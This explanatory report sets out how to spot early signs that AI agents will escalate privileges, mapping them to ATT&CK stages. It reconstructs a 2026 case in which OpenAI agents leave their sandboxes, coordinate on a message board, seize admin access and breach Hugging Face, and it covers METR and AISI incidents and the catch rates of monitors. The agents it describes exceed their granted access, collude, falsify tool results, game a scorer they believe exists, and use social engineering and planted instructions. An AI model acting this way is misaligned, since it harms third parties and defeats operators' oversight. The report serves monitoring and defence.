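# Early warning signs before an AI agent attempts privilege escalation

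## What is privilege escalation by an AI agent, and what counts as a warning sign?

In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining access or powers in a system beyond those its owner granted. In the textbook case, described in Lindemulder and Kosinski's *What is privilege escalation?*, a human attacker takes over a basic user account and moves up from it to an administrator's. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take many steps on its own, such as running commands or browsing. Agents can escalate too, sometimes without an attacker, because an agent may gain access nobody meant it to have while trying to finish an ordinary job. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

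Whether warning signs are reliable depends on what the agent already had permission to do and on what makes an event a warning sign.

### What an agent may do

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that has lasting objectives, plans over several steps and uses tools to affect outside systems. A model that only answers single questions lacks all three features. An agent repeatedly acts, observes the result and uses it to plan the next action. A "permission denied" message is one such result, so the next action may be an attempt to get around the restriction.

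In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to add a chart to a company's web page and get the tests to pass. The agent tries to install a charting package it needs, but the installation fails because the agent lacks permission.

Several layers set this agent's permissions, the actions it is authorized to take. The account it runs under determines which files it can read and change. It holds a credential (a password, key or token that proves identity and unlocks access), here a token for reading the company's code. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, limits what it can reach. Network rules let it contact only the company's store of approved packages. Its written instructions include the developer's request and any standing rules, such as "do not change system settings". Software enforces every layer except the instructions, so the agent can disregard those without being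 blocked.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that an agent should have only the tools, permissions and credentials its task needs. In practice, limits are looser. According to the paper, Anthropic sandboxes only some of its internal agents. Google describes a more flexible system, in which a policy engine checks each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or asks the user.

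### How an agent goes beyond its permissions

Security testers call escalation vertical when someone gains access to resources reserved for a more privileged account, and horizontal when they gain access to those of another account at the same level. Y-Security's *Testing for Privilege Escalation* (2024) gives the horizontal example of an online-banking customer who accesses another customer's information. The coding agent would escalate vertically by making itself administrator of the machine, and horizontally by using a colleague's token. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real vertical case. Someone at the company asked its model Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automatic check stopped it.

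Agents also use access that is technically open but lies outside the task. It therefore makes more sense to measure escalation against what the operator granted, as expressed in the task and instructions, than against what the machine allows. Suppose an agent opens payroll files in a shared folder that everyone on the development machine can read. This isn't escalation in the classic sense, because the agent's account already had that access. Some of the serious cases of 2026 began the same way. Charnock and colleagues report that a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's cybersecurity test machines live internet access, and that models that were supposed to be isolated went on to compromise the production systems of three organisations. A definition that required an agent to defeat a control would exclude those models' first step, which was connecting to the internet.

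Under the wider definition, somebody must judge what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automatic check on the company's coding agent, sets a strict rule that whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a codebase) therefore does not authorise a mass deletion. Even with that rule, the check makes mistakes about consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but treated an earlier remark by the user as approval.

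### The stages in ATT&CK

ATT&CK is the standard vocabulary for describing the steps that lead to an escalation. It is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It sorts behaviour into tactics, which are an attacker's short-term goals, and techniques, which are the means of reaching them (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The version current since October 2026 has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026), but only a few of the tactics matter here.

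MITRE defines Reconnaissance as gathering information to plan future operations, such as the initial break-in. Discovery is learning about a system from inside it. It includes looking up files, accounts, permission groups, network connections and installed security software, and checking whether the machine is a sandbox. Credential Access is stealing account names and passwords, which includes searching for credentials stored insecurely, for instance in a plain text file. MITRE defines Privilege Escalation more narrowly than the definition above, as gaining higher-level permissions, commonly through a system weakness, misconfiguration or vulnerability. Older research also refers to Defense Evasion, a tactic that MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in its *Updates* for April 2026.

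An agent that looks around its sandbox is, strictly speaking, doing discovery, though people often call it reconnaissance. Reconnaissance helps an attacker plan a break-in, but the operator started the agent inside the system with a working account. (An agent that probes another company's servers from its sandbox is doing reconnaissance against that company.) The distinction matters because reconnaissance often happens entirely outside the defender's view, as Portland State University's *Adversary Models* points out, whereas discovery takes place on machines the operator owns and can log. An operator is therefore in a better position to see an agent's early steps than a defender is to see an outside attacker's.

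Discovery is hard to tell apart from ordinary work. Strom and colleagues give the example of a simple command that displays a machine's network settings. It belongs under Discovery because attackers use it, but people also run it all the time to fix a connection. An alert on every use would be excessive, and they suggest that keeping a record for later reference may be enough. The catalogue is also built around an adversary, usually an external one. Applying its labels to an agent describes the behaviour and leaves the motive open, which is useful because Anthropic attributes many of its own cases to "overeager" agents that were trying to help.

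### What makes a behaviour a precursor

Incident responders call early signs of an incident precursors. Rapid7 (2017), summarising guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, separates precursors, which suggest that an incident may occur in future, from indicators, which suggest that one is happening or has happened. For example, traces of a vulnerability scanner in a web server's log are a precursor, while an antivirus alert is an indicator. Rapid7 adds that response teams rarely get precursors for actual incidents and mostly see indicators first. The two categories overlap, since NIST's definition of *indicator* includes signs that an attack is imminent.

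Neither of two established definitions quite fits an agent. The IADC Lexicon's *Precursor* defines the term as a sign that an attacker "may be preparing to cause an incident", but an agent that lists files to fix a bug is not preparing to cause one, even if it escalates ten minutes later. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) uses a stricter definition from safety engineering, under which a precursor is an event that must occur for the accident to follow. That would exclude a search for credentials, because an agent can find a token without searching for one.

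A more workable definition is statistical. A precursor is a behaviour that a person or program can observe, that occurs before an escalation attempt, and that is more common in runs that lead to an attempt than in runs that do not. Reading the project's instructions file comes before nearly every escalation by a coding agent and is easy to observe, but it also comes before nearly every harmless run, so it does not help a monitor predict an attempt. Evidence most often lacks this comparison with harmless runs. For example, an incident report can establish that an agent searched for passwords before it broke in, but not how many other agents searched for passwords that week and then continued their tasks without breaking in.

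Coming first also needs a fixed point to come before. The natural one is the first try at using access that nobody granted. Searching for a token falls before that point, and trying the token falls on it. Here is how the coding agent's afternoon might go:

| Step after the failed installation | ATT&CK stage | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the error message, lists the project's files | Discovery | Ordinary |
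| Checks which groups its account belongs to | Discovery | Ordinary, since the error concerned permissions |
| Reads settings files outside the project folder | Discovery | Ambiguous |
| Searches the machine for stored tokens | Credential Access | Ambiguous about what comes next, though many operators would forbid the search itself |
| Tries a colleague's token | Privilege Escalation (horizontal) | Over the line |

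If the agent had stopped at any point before the last row and asked the developer for help, the earlier steps would have been harmless. In a closely similar case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began systematically searching settings for other tokens instead of asking for permission. Anthropic's check blocks this kind of search because the tokens might belong to a different task. It lets the agent's built-in tools for reading and searching files run without review because they don't change anything.

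The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concludes that monitoring should follow whole sequences of actions. A package installation, a credential lookup and an outbound request each look ordinary alone. Similarly, the settings files in the table matter mostly because of the row that follows them.

### Where the signs appear

The most direct record of an agent's behavior is its transcript, which lists in order the commands it issues, the files it edits and the tools it calls. The coding agent's transcript would contain its search for tokens word for word. A separate record builds up on the machine and the network, regardless of what the agent's own software logs. The data types in ATT&CK include process creation, file access, new logon sessions and new network connections, so the use of the colleague's token would show up as a logon under the wrong name. These records are harder to interpret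 because they lack the user's request, but they can be used to check the transcript. Charnock and colleagues cite agents that learned to falsify the record of their tool calls.

The chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, is the only record that might contain a plan before the model takes any step of it. For example, the coding agent might write that another account probably has the rights it needs, several steps before it looks for one. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that access to this text raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

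Anthropic nevertheless withholds the agent's reasoning from its check on Claude Code, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic worries that an agent's own justifications ("the user implicitly approved this earlier") could lead the checking model to a bad decision, and in its tests the check did worse when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results. The company treats the two approaches as complementary, since a check on actions can catch an agent that conceals its reasoning and a monitor of reasoning can catch one whose actions still look harmless.

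### How to measure a warning sign

A warning sign's sensitivity is the share of escalation attempts that it precedes. If ten agents use somebody else's token and eight of them searched for tokens first, searching for tokens has a sensitivity of 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that show the sign anyway. Precision is the share of alarms that come before a real attempt. A sign with high sensitivity and a low false-alarm rate can still have poor precision, because harmless runs far outnumber runs with an escalation attempt.

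In practice, these figures depend on who or what is checking for the sign, as well as on the sign itself. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the company's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

On real sessions the check did slightly worse. Anthropic reported earlier that it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real overeager actions, which is a small sample. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a considerably higher miss rate, particularly because file edits went unmonitored. All of these numbers measure how well a check recognises a dangerous action when an agent proposes it, so they are little help in judging whether an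 earlier, milder action predicts a dangerous one.

Lead time is the interval between the first detectable sign and the escalation it precedes. How much lead time is enough depends on who or what has to respond. An automatic block needs only the instant before a command runs. Human review is slower, and Charnock and colleagues note that monitoring often runs after the fact, so the harm may already be done by the time someone reviews the session. If an agent searches for access tokens two minutes before using them, the search gives no warning to a reviewer who reads flagged sessions the next morning.

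## What did OpenAI's agents do in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in?

The fullest dated record of signs before an escalation is in the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, about six weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It begins on 20 April with a stray file on an internal server. Agents gained administrator rights on that server on 26 June and first took data from Hugging Face on 11 July. Whether OpenAI really had more than two months' notice depends on which escalation one measures from and on how much a sign from one agent can reveal about a different agent weeks later.

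### From a stray file to an administrator token

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that could fetch packages from the internet. OpenAI intended the agents in those sandboxes to reach the store and nothing beyond it, and most of them to work in isolation from each other. But many of them shared one credential for the store, which let them write files as well as read them.

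An agent first wrote an arbitrary file to the store on 20 April at 07:59 (all times are UTC). OpenAI gives no purpose for the file, and it may have had none. Such files can appear by accident. On 8 May, an agent in training could not open several online documents it needed for a spreadsheet task. After reasoning for a long time, it tried server-side request forgery, an attack that gets a server to send a request the attacker cannot send directly. The attempt failed but left a file in the store as a by-product.

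On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's chain of thought, which includes "Could communicate by uploading note" and "but likely no". At 17:06 the agent posted a note in the store asking any other agent to upload the file. The next day, agents that were probing the store for their own reasons began finding such notes and leaving more. The notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. This required no software flaw, because the shared credential already allowed agents to write to the store.

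Also on 13 May, 59 days before the breach, a second agent with filtered web access looked for the same protein file. When ordinary searches failed, it guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and used a Hugging Face user's token, already exposed on the internet, to try to find the file.

Agents first got request forgery through the store to work at 18:24 on 26 May, partly thanks to information on the board. This gave sandboxed agents indirect access to the internet. The same evening, agents with filtered web access found six exposed Hugging Face tokens, wrote to a repository there, and set up a small program on the site to relay their requests elsewhere. This Hugging Face activity came from an unrelated research workload, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting it to the July break-in.

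On 12 June an agent used the same request-forgery technique to reach one of the store's own internal interfaces, which returned its version number. In ATT&CK's terms this is discovery, though the agent needed an exploit to do it. On 17 June agents held their first confirmed two-way exchange on a second copy of the store. On 26 June at 06:32, agents first explicitly shared the technique's syntax on the board.

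Less than 14 hours later, at 20:15, agents obtained an administrator token for the store. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. One of them wrote in its chain of thought, "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. The agents got the token through a flaw in how the store renewed tokens, which was different from the flaw in the morning's post. OpenAI does not claim that the post led to the token.

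### From the administrator token to Hugging Face

The agents used their administrator access for about eight days, mostly to run their own commands on the store and to share results. OpenAI staff let the tests continue after an alert on 27 June. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July, removed the shared credential from new workloads, and blocked the flaw behind the administrator token. The rebuild also erased the message board.

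The agents then had to start again in a stricter environment, and they were much faster the second time. Three requests for outside addresses failed at the rebuilt store at 12:56 on 6 July, and one succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July. The first data from Hugging Face came just over three days later. In the spring, the agents had taken a month to get from their first indirect internet access to the administrator token.

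Training is one likely reason. OpenAI notes that the internal research model behind most of the July activity was being trained while the first board and the improvised internet access existed. Its reviews found that training had rewarded some agents for using improvised channels. This probably made agents more likely to try such channels later, even after the message store was wiped, because deleting the messages did not change the model.

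A second account of July comes from two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, put the first message on the new main board at about 23:00 on 8 July. OpenAI puts the first write to that board at 16:01. The two times may describe different steps by the same agent, because Wijk and colleagues report that the agent that started the board discovered it could create folders in the store seven hours before it used a folder name to ask for help. That would make 16:01 the first test and 23:00 the first message, although neither team makes this connection.

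At around 08:00 on 9 July the same agent found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked relevant to its task. In the investigators' paraphrase, it considered asking the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. It then posted about the dataset, and some agents took up the search. Agents had been asking for public material from Hugging Face since the previous day, but this post, made about 45 hours before the breach, was a request for a way past a restriction.

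Also on 9 July, an agent gained root access, meaning full control, on the parent virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. Later that night, a second agent independently did the same. It tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It then got out by exploiting the package store. This is one of the clearest examples in the record of a single agent being blocked and then finding a way around the block. Meanwhile, other agents had taken over a customer's sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing company, and that sandbox later served as a staging ground for the attack.

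An agent called 38148c found Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset at 09:41 on 10 July, then posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 valid tokens, all with write permission, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials. Early the next morning, the agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited a file-disclosure flaw, and at 04:38 one of Hugging Face's production servers returned internal configuration data. Another agent ran the first commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07, eleven and a half hours later.

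### How much lead time each sign gave

The table gives the time from each sign to each of the two main escalations, calculated from the times in OpenAI's report. "After" means the sign came too late to warn of that escalation.

| Sign | Before the administrator token (26 June, 20:15) | Before the first Hugging Face data (11 July, 04:38) |
|---|---|---|
| First stray file in the store (20 April, 07:59) | 67 days 12 hours | 81 days 21 hours |
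| First message to other agents (12 May, 17:06) | 45 days 3 hours | 59 days 12 hours |
| First indirect internet access (26 May, 18:24) | 31 days 2 hours | 45 days 10 hours |
| Technique shared on the board (26 June, 06:32) | 13 hours 43 minutes | 14 days 22 hours |
| Administrator token (26 June, 20:15) | The escalation itself | 14 days 8 hours |
| Internet access regained (8 July, 00:06) | 11 days 4 hours after | 3 days 5 hours |
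| Root access on the parent machine (9 July, no clock time) | 12 to 13 days after | 29 to 53 hours |
| Hugging Face tokens found (10 July, 09:41) | 13 days 13 hours after | 18 hours 57 minutes |

Whether the administrator token counts as a warning sign depends on which escalation is being predicted. It was a warning sign for the Hugging Face break-in, which came two weeks later, but for someone protecting the package store, it was the failure that earlier signs should have helped to prevent. Agents found the Hugging Face tokens almost two weeks after taking over the store, so those tokens could not have served as a warning of the takeover.

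Under a stricter definition, an escalation attempt begins with the first try at using access that nobody granted. By that definition, the earliest attempt in this record is the failed request forgery of 8 May, and only the stray file of 20 April comes before it, by 18 days. The use of a found Hugging Face token on 13 May and of a software flaw to reach the internet indirectly on 26 May are then further escalations. Most rows of the table are smaller oversteps that came before larger ones, so an operator could often have treated the "early signs" as incidents in their own right, without predicting anything. An operator who had done so on 8 May would have had about nine weeks before the breach.

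The earlier signs were also less specific. The stray file gave by far the longest warning, but nothing about it pointed to administrator rights, let alone to Hugging Face. When an agent posted working Hugging Face tokens for others to use, the likely target was obvious, but less than a day remained. Even 19 hours is enough for a person to read an alert and stop a test, though 10 July 2026 was a Friday and the weekend may have slowed a response.

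### The agents on the message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent wrote on discovering the board, "There is a shared message board ... We've found other agents!" About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Many had been given tasks that turned out to be unsolvable.

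About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so using the board would have predicted participation with a precision of about 58%, which is high for such a simple behaviour. But this figure overstates the sign's value, because Wijk and colleagues counted an agent as taking part if it did anything clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Some of the 700 may have done nothing worse than that.

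Agents were also recruited to the attack through the board. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. The share rose quickly once 38148c's file-disclosure technique had worked, and more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. An agent reading the board on 11 July was far more likely to go on to attack another company than one reading it on 9 July, because the messages had changed, but the two readings look almost identical in a transcript.

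Most of the agents joined without being ordered to. The investigators had an AI model tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several tags for each. The model tagged 97 as interested in how the test was scored, since they hoped that Hugging Face held clues about the scorer. It tagged 25 as acting on a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help peers. The investigators did not have time to check these tags in detail.

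Many of the agents that joined had recognised that the attack was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes a case in which an agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

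One agent declined to take part at all. In the investigators' paraphrase, it worked out that another agent was probably behind a Hugging Face account that had uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious activity, and concluded that it should avoid it. A few others refused only particular actions. One continued to use its stolen credentials but chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email complied.

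These cases make it harder to use the chain of thought as a warning. A monitor that flagged every agent for writing "this is out of scope" would have caught the one that refused along with many that carried on. It would have needed the next sentence to tell them apart, because that was where one agent decided to stop and the others found a reason to continue. None of the agents in the transcripts tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only between three and six that considered it. One of them reasoned, in paraphrase, that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

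### Why these are signs of a population

The table covers different agents, not one agent that grew bolder over twelve weeks. Each began with its own task and no memory of the earlier runs. The agent that asked for a protein file in May was in a training run, and nothing links it to a later break-in. The agents that took over the store in June were taking a cybersecurity test, and those that attacked Hugging Face started after the rebuild.

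The environment the agents shared and the model most of them ran on persisted across runs. Agents also passed knowledge from one run to another through the board. For instance, the agent that started the July board had a limited budget. About ten hours in, a new agent arrived with the same task and much more budget left, and the first agent sent it a file of notes on everything tried so far. The new agent later coordinated hundreds of others. Its own transcript would contain little of the earlier probing that made its work possible, because another agent had done it.

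The amount of warning depended on whether a monitor tracked all the agents or only one. Across all the agents, the first message came 59 days before the breach. But an agent that found the board on the afternoon of 11 July usually joined the attack very quickly, so a monitor watching only that agent had little time to react. A monitor that scored the 12 May run by itself would have seen only an agent with a missing file leaving a polite note, which gave little cause for alarm.

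The important change came when a second agent read what the first had written and answered it, which was visible only by looking across runs. Activity then grew quickly, and in July, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one. Counting the separate agents writing to the store would have detected this without anyone having to interpret what they wrote.

Communication does not explain everything. The two agents that gained root access on 9 July did so independently. The founder of the main July board didn't know that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier in a different part of the store. Agents running on the same model, with similar tasks and the same tools, tend to arrive at the same ideas, so some of this would probably have happened without a board. Either way, an operator can treat one agent's unexpected behavior as evidence about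 all the others running on the same model, including those that have not started yet.

Some individual agents showed warning signs of their own. Agent 38148c posted the tokens 19 hours before it extracted the first data, and the second agent with root access met a refusal before it found a way around it. A monitor that watches single agents might catch sequences like these, but they cover only the last day or two of the twelve weeks.

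### How far the record can be trusted

Hugging Face's separate reconstruction of the attack, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The company estimates that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, which fits OpenAI's time of 04:38 on 11 July for the first data. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

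By that count, at least 28% of the recovered actions came before the breach. Hugging Face could not have used them as a warning, because it recovered them afterwards from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. Its reconstruction starts on 9 July, so it leaves out what agents had done on Hugging Face's platform in May. When Willison (2026) commented on the timeline in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* on 28 July, OpenAI had still not explained in detail how its agents had left their sandbox. Most of the signs from April to June were on OpenAI's own machines, where outsiders could not look for them.

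The independent check did little to fill that gap. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resemble ones METR had earlier proposed for such cases. OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. Nearly everything the investigators examined dates from 7 July or later. They saw one transcript from before the rebuild, from the first agent believed to have gained administrator access, which also shows the agent discovering a message board. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not set out to confirm it. What is known about 20 April to 26 June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account, though the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings.

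To check how complete their material was within the scope of their investigation, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and traced 99 of them to agents whose transcripts they held. Their first set of about 285 transcripts had contained only around 30% of the relevant activity, and they substantially revised their findings each time OpenAI supplied more. About 7% of the transcripts they finally reviewed contained tool results that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests, so the record isn't perfectly reliable.

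The roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, were too much for three people to read. The investigators left most of the reading and much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered some of the attackers. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it described a code change without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. They noticed no outright lies, but were not confident that they would have. Hugging Face also used AI, running its forensic analysis on GLM 5.2, an openly available model, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

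For this reason, the counts of agents and the summaries of their motives deserve more caution than the quotations do. The lead times in the table come from OpenAI's timestamps, not from the investigators' analysis, but the timestamps aren't entirely clear either. OpenAI dates the first use of the store to reach arbitrary outside hosts to 26 May, then lists a "first arbitrary-destination" request on 4 June.

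Hindsight is the harder problem, because OpenAI searched for early signs after it knew about the break-in. It labels many entries "first known" or "first confirmed", so it may have missed earlier signs. More importantly, its report gives no count of the agents that wrote odd files to the store that spring and then simply finished their tasks.

The closest available figures to such a count are from July. The part of the store's cache that hosted the main board held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it. After an initial inspection of the roughly 18.8 million that were not messages, Wijk and colleagues judged that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary package traffic and over 90% came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks, so an unusual entry there usually came from cheating by then. OpenAI has published no equivalent figure for April or May, when a warning would have been most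 useful.

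## What sets off an agent's search for more access?

The agent that first attempted request forgery and the agent that left the first note in OpenAI's package store could not finish their tasks because they lacked access to the files they needed. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks. Both agents kept looking for a way to finish.

An impossible task is a condition rather than a precursor because it exists before the agent acts, and an operator can sometimes know about it before starting the run. The 2026 incidents point to two more such conditions, a long working budget and a model trained to persist.

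### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face. The test gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. Some vulnerabilities can't be used to reach the flag, and the people who build such a test can't always tell which. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible.

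OpenAI reviewed its own evaluations and found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Unsolved tasks outnumbered solved ones by about 13 to 1 among the discussed tasks (93% to 7%), but by only about 0.28 to 1 in the whole test (198 to 700). The first ratio is about 47 times the second, so if OpenAI counted each discussed task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Agents would also have discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks, because the other 93% of discussed tasks could include no more than 198 unsolved ones.

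But this counts tasks rather than runs, and an operator needs to know how likely an agent with an impossible task is to look for another way. The July figures allow a rough upper limit. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main board. If there were 20,000 agents, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Even if all the agents on the board came from that group, they would be only 27% of it, and a smaller share if OpenAI launched more agents. Most agents with unsolved tasks apparently never used the board, though they may have probed elsewhere.

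Some of the 47-fold difference may also come from how long the agents run, rather than from any change in how an agent works once it is stuck. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while an agent with an impossible task may continue until its budget runs out, which gives it much more time to find the board.

The number of unsolved tasks is also an imperfect measure of how many are impossible. The creators' estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible would mean roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that went unsolved. The estimate may be too high, or some of the correct answers may have come from agents that got the flag by a forbidden route, since OpenAI's version of the test did not check which vulnerability an agent had used.

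Within a single run, probing can start before the agent gives up on the intended route. The agent that founded the main July board was looking for leaks in the package store seven hours before it asked other agents for help. By the time it asked, it had concluded its task was impossible, because nothing in the target program used the output of the bug it was supposed to exploit. A monitor that waited for the agent to write that its task was impossible could have missed hours of probing.

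A mistaken belief about its task can lead an agent to seek more access. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They thought these flags would not count, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, largely to learn how to get past this scorer. OpenAI ran no such scorer, and as far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

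### More time to look

OpenAI also found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board. It gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow, to measure the limits of their abilities. Participation in the board rose with reasoning effort. Many of the July agents ran for several days.

Longer runs can produce more oversteps even if the agents are no more inclined to overstep at any given moment. Suppose a stuck agent has a 1% chance of finding an unauthorised route in each hour. The chance that it has found one is about 10% after 10 hours and just over 50% after 72 hours. In that case, an operator could lower the risk by ending stuck runs sooner, without having to detect anything.

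The hourly chance may also rise as an agent runs out of ordinary ideas, in which case monitoring would matter most late in a run. OpenAI's account gives this some support, since it describes models that rarely gave up and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time. A chart of participation against total effort can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Agents that had nearly used up their budgets posed a different risk. On the July board, some agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, such as taking down the program they were supposed to attack. The persuaded agents had little to lose, and the results helped the rest of the group. An alarm set only for long budgets would have missed them.

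### Hard tasks at four companies

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR looked for the same pattern in the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to complete the task or appear to do so. METR defines overreach as knowingly going beyond the user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources the agent was not meant to have. METR was not aware of any agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This fits the OpenAI record, in which agents mostly sought access that seemed useful for a task.

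METR's evidence consists of 44 incidents, according to secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR collected them from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests. These known cases can show that overreach happens on hard tasks at several companies, but not how often hard tasks lead to it.

The closest figure to a rate, which secureainow also reports from the same review, is that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. This doesn't establish that agents cheat more when tasks are harder, because the figure leaves out failed runs. For example, agents might succeed by cheating in 5 of every 100 runs on both easy and hard tasks. If another 75 runs succeeded honestly on an easy task, cheating would account for 6% of the successes, but if only 26 did on a hard task, it would account for 16%.

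An agent can cheat without escalating its privileges. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the incident, it found that the vast majority of cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Many of those agents used only access they already had.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident about two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it switched off the developers' misuse filters and gave the agents open internet access.

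In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 in one sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Separately, an agent tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them.

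The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security team stopped the runs on 28 July after an alert about unusual traffic. The investigation also found that agents had cooperated in a similar way to those at OpenAI. One agent had posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

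The agent tried to run its code on machines that neither AISI nor the machines' owners had given it permission to use, which makes this an escalation attempt under the wider definition. It doesn't count under the narrow one, because no agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems, and AISI had granted the internet access on purpose.

AISI partly attributes the behaviour to the difficulty of the challenge and to a misconfigured prompt, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. That belief was wrong, like the ExploitGym agents' belief about the scorer. But in some runs the agent acted the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so an agent can start searching elsewhere even when a task does not look impossible.

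The other reasons AISI gives are the agent's persistence, the open internet connection and the lack of any instruction against social engineering or misusing that connection. AISI notes that it was not previously clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

### Does the model matter more than the task?

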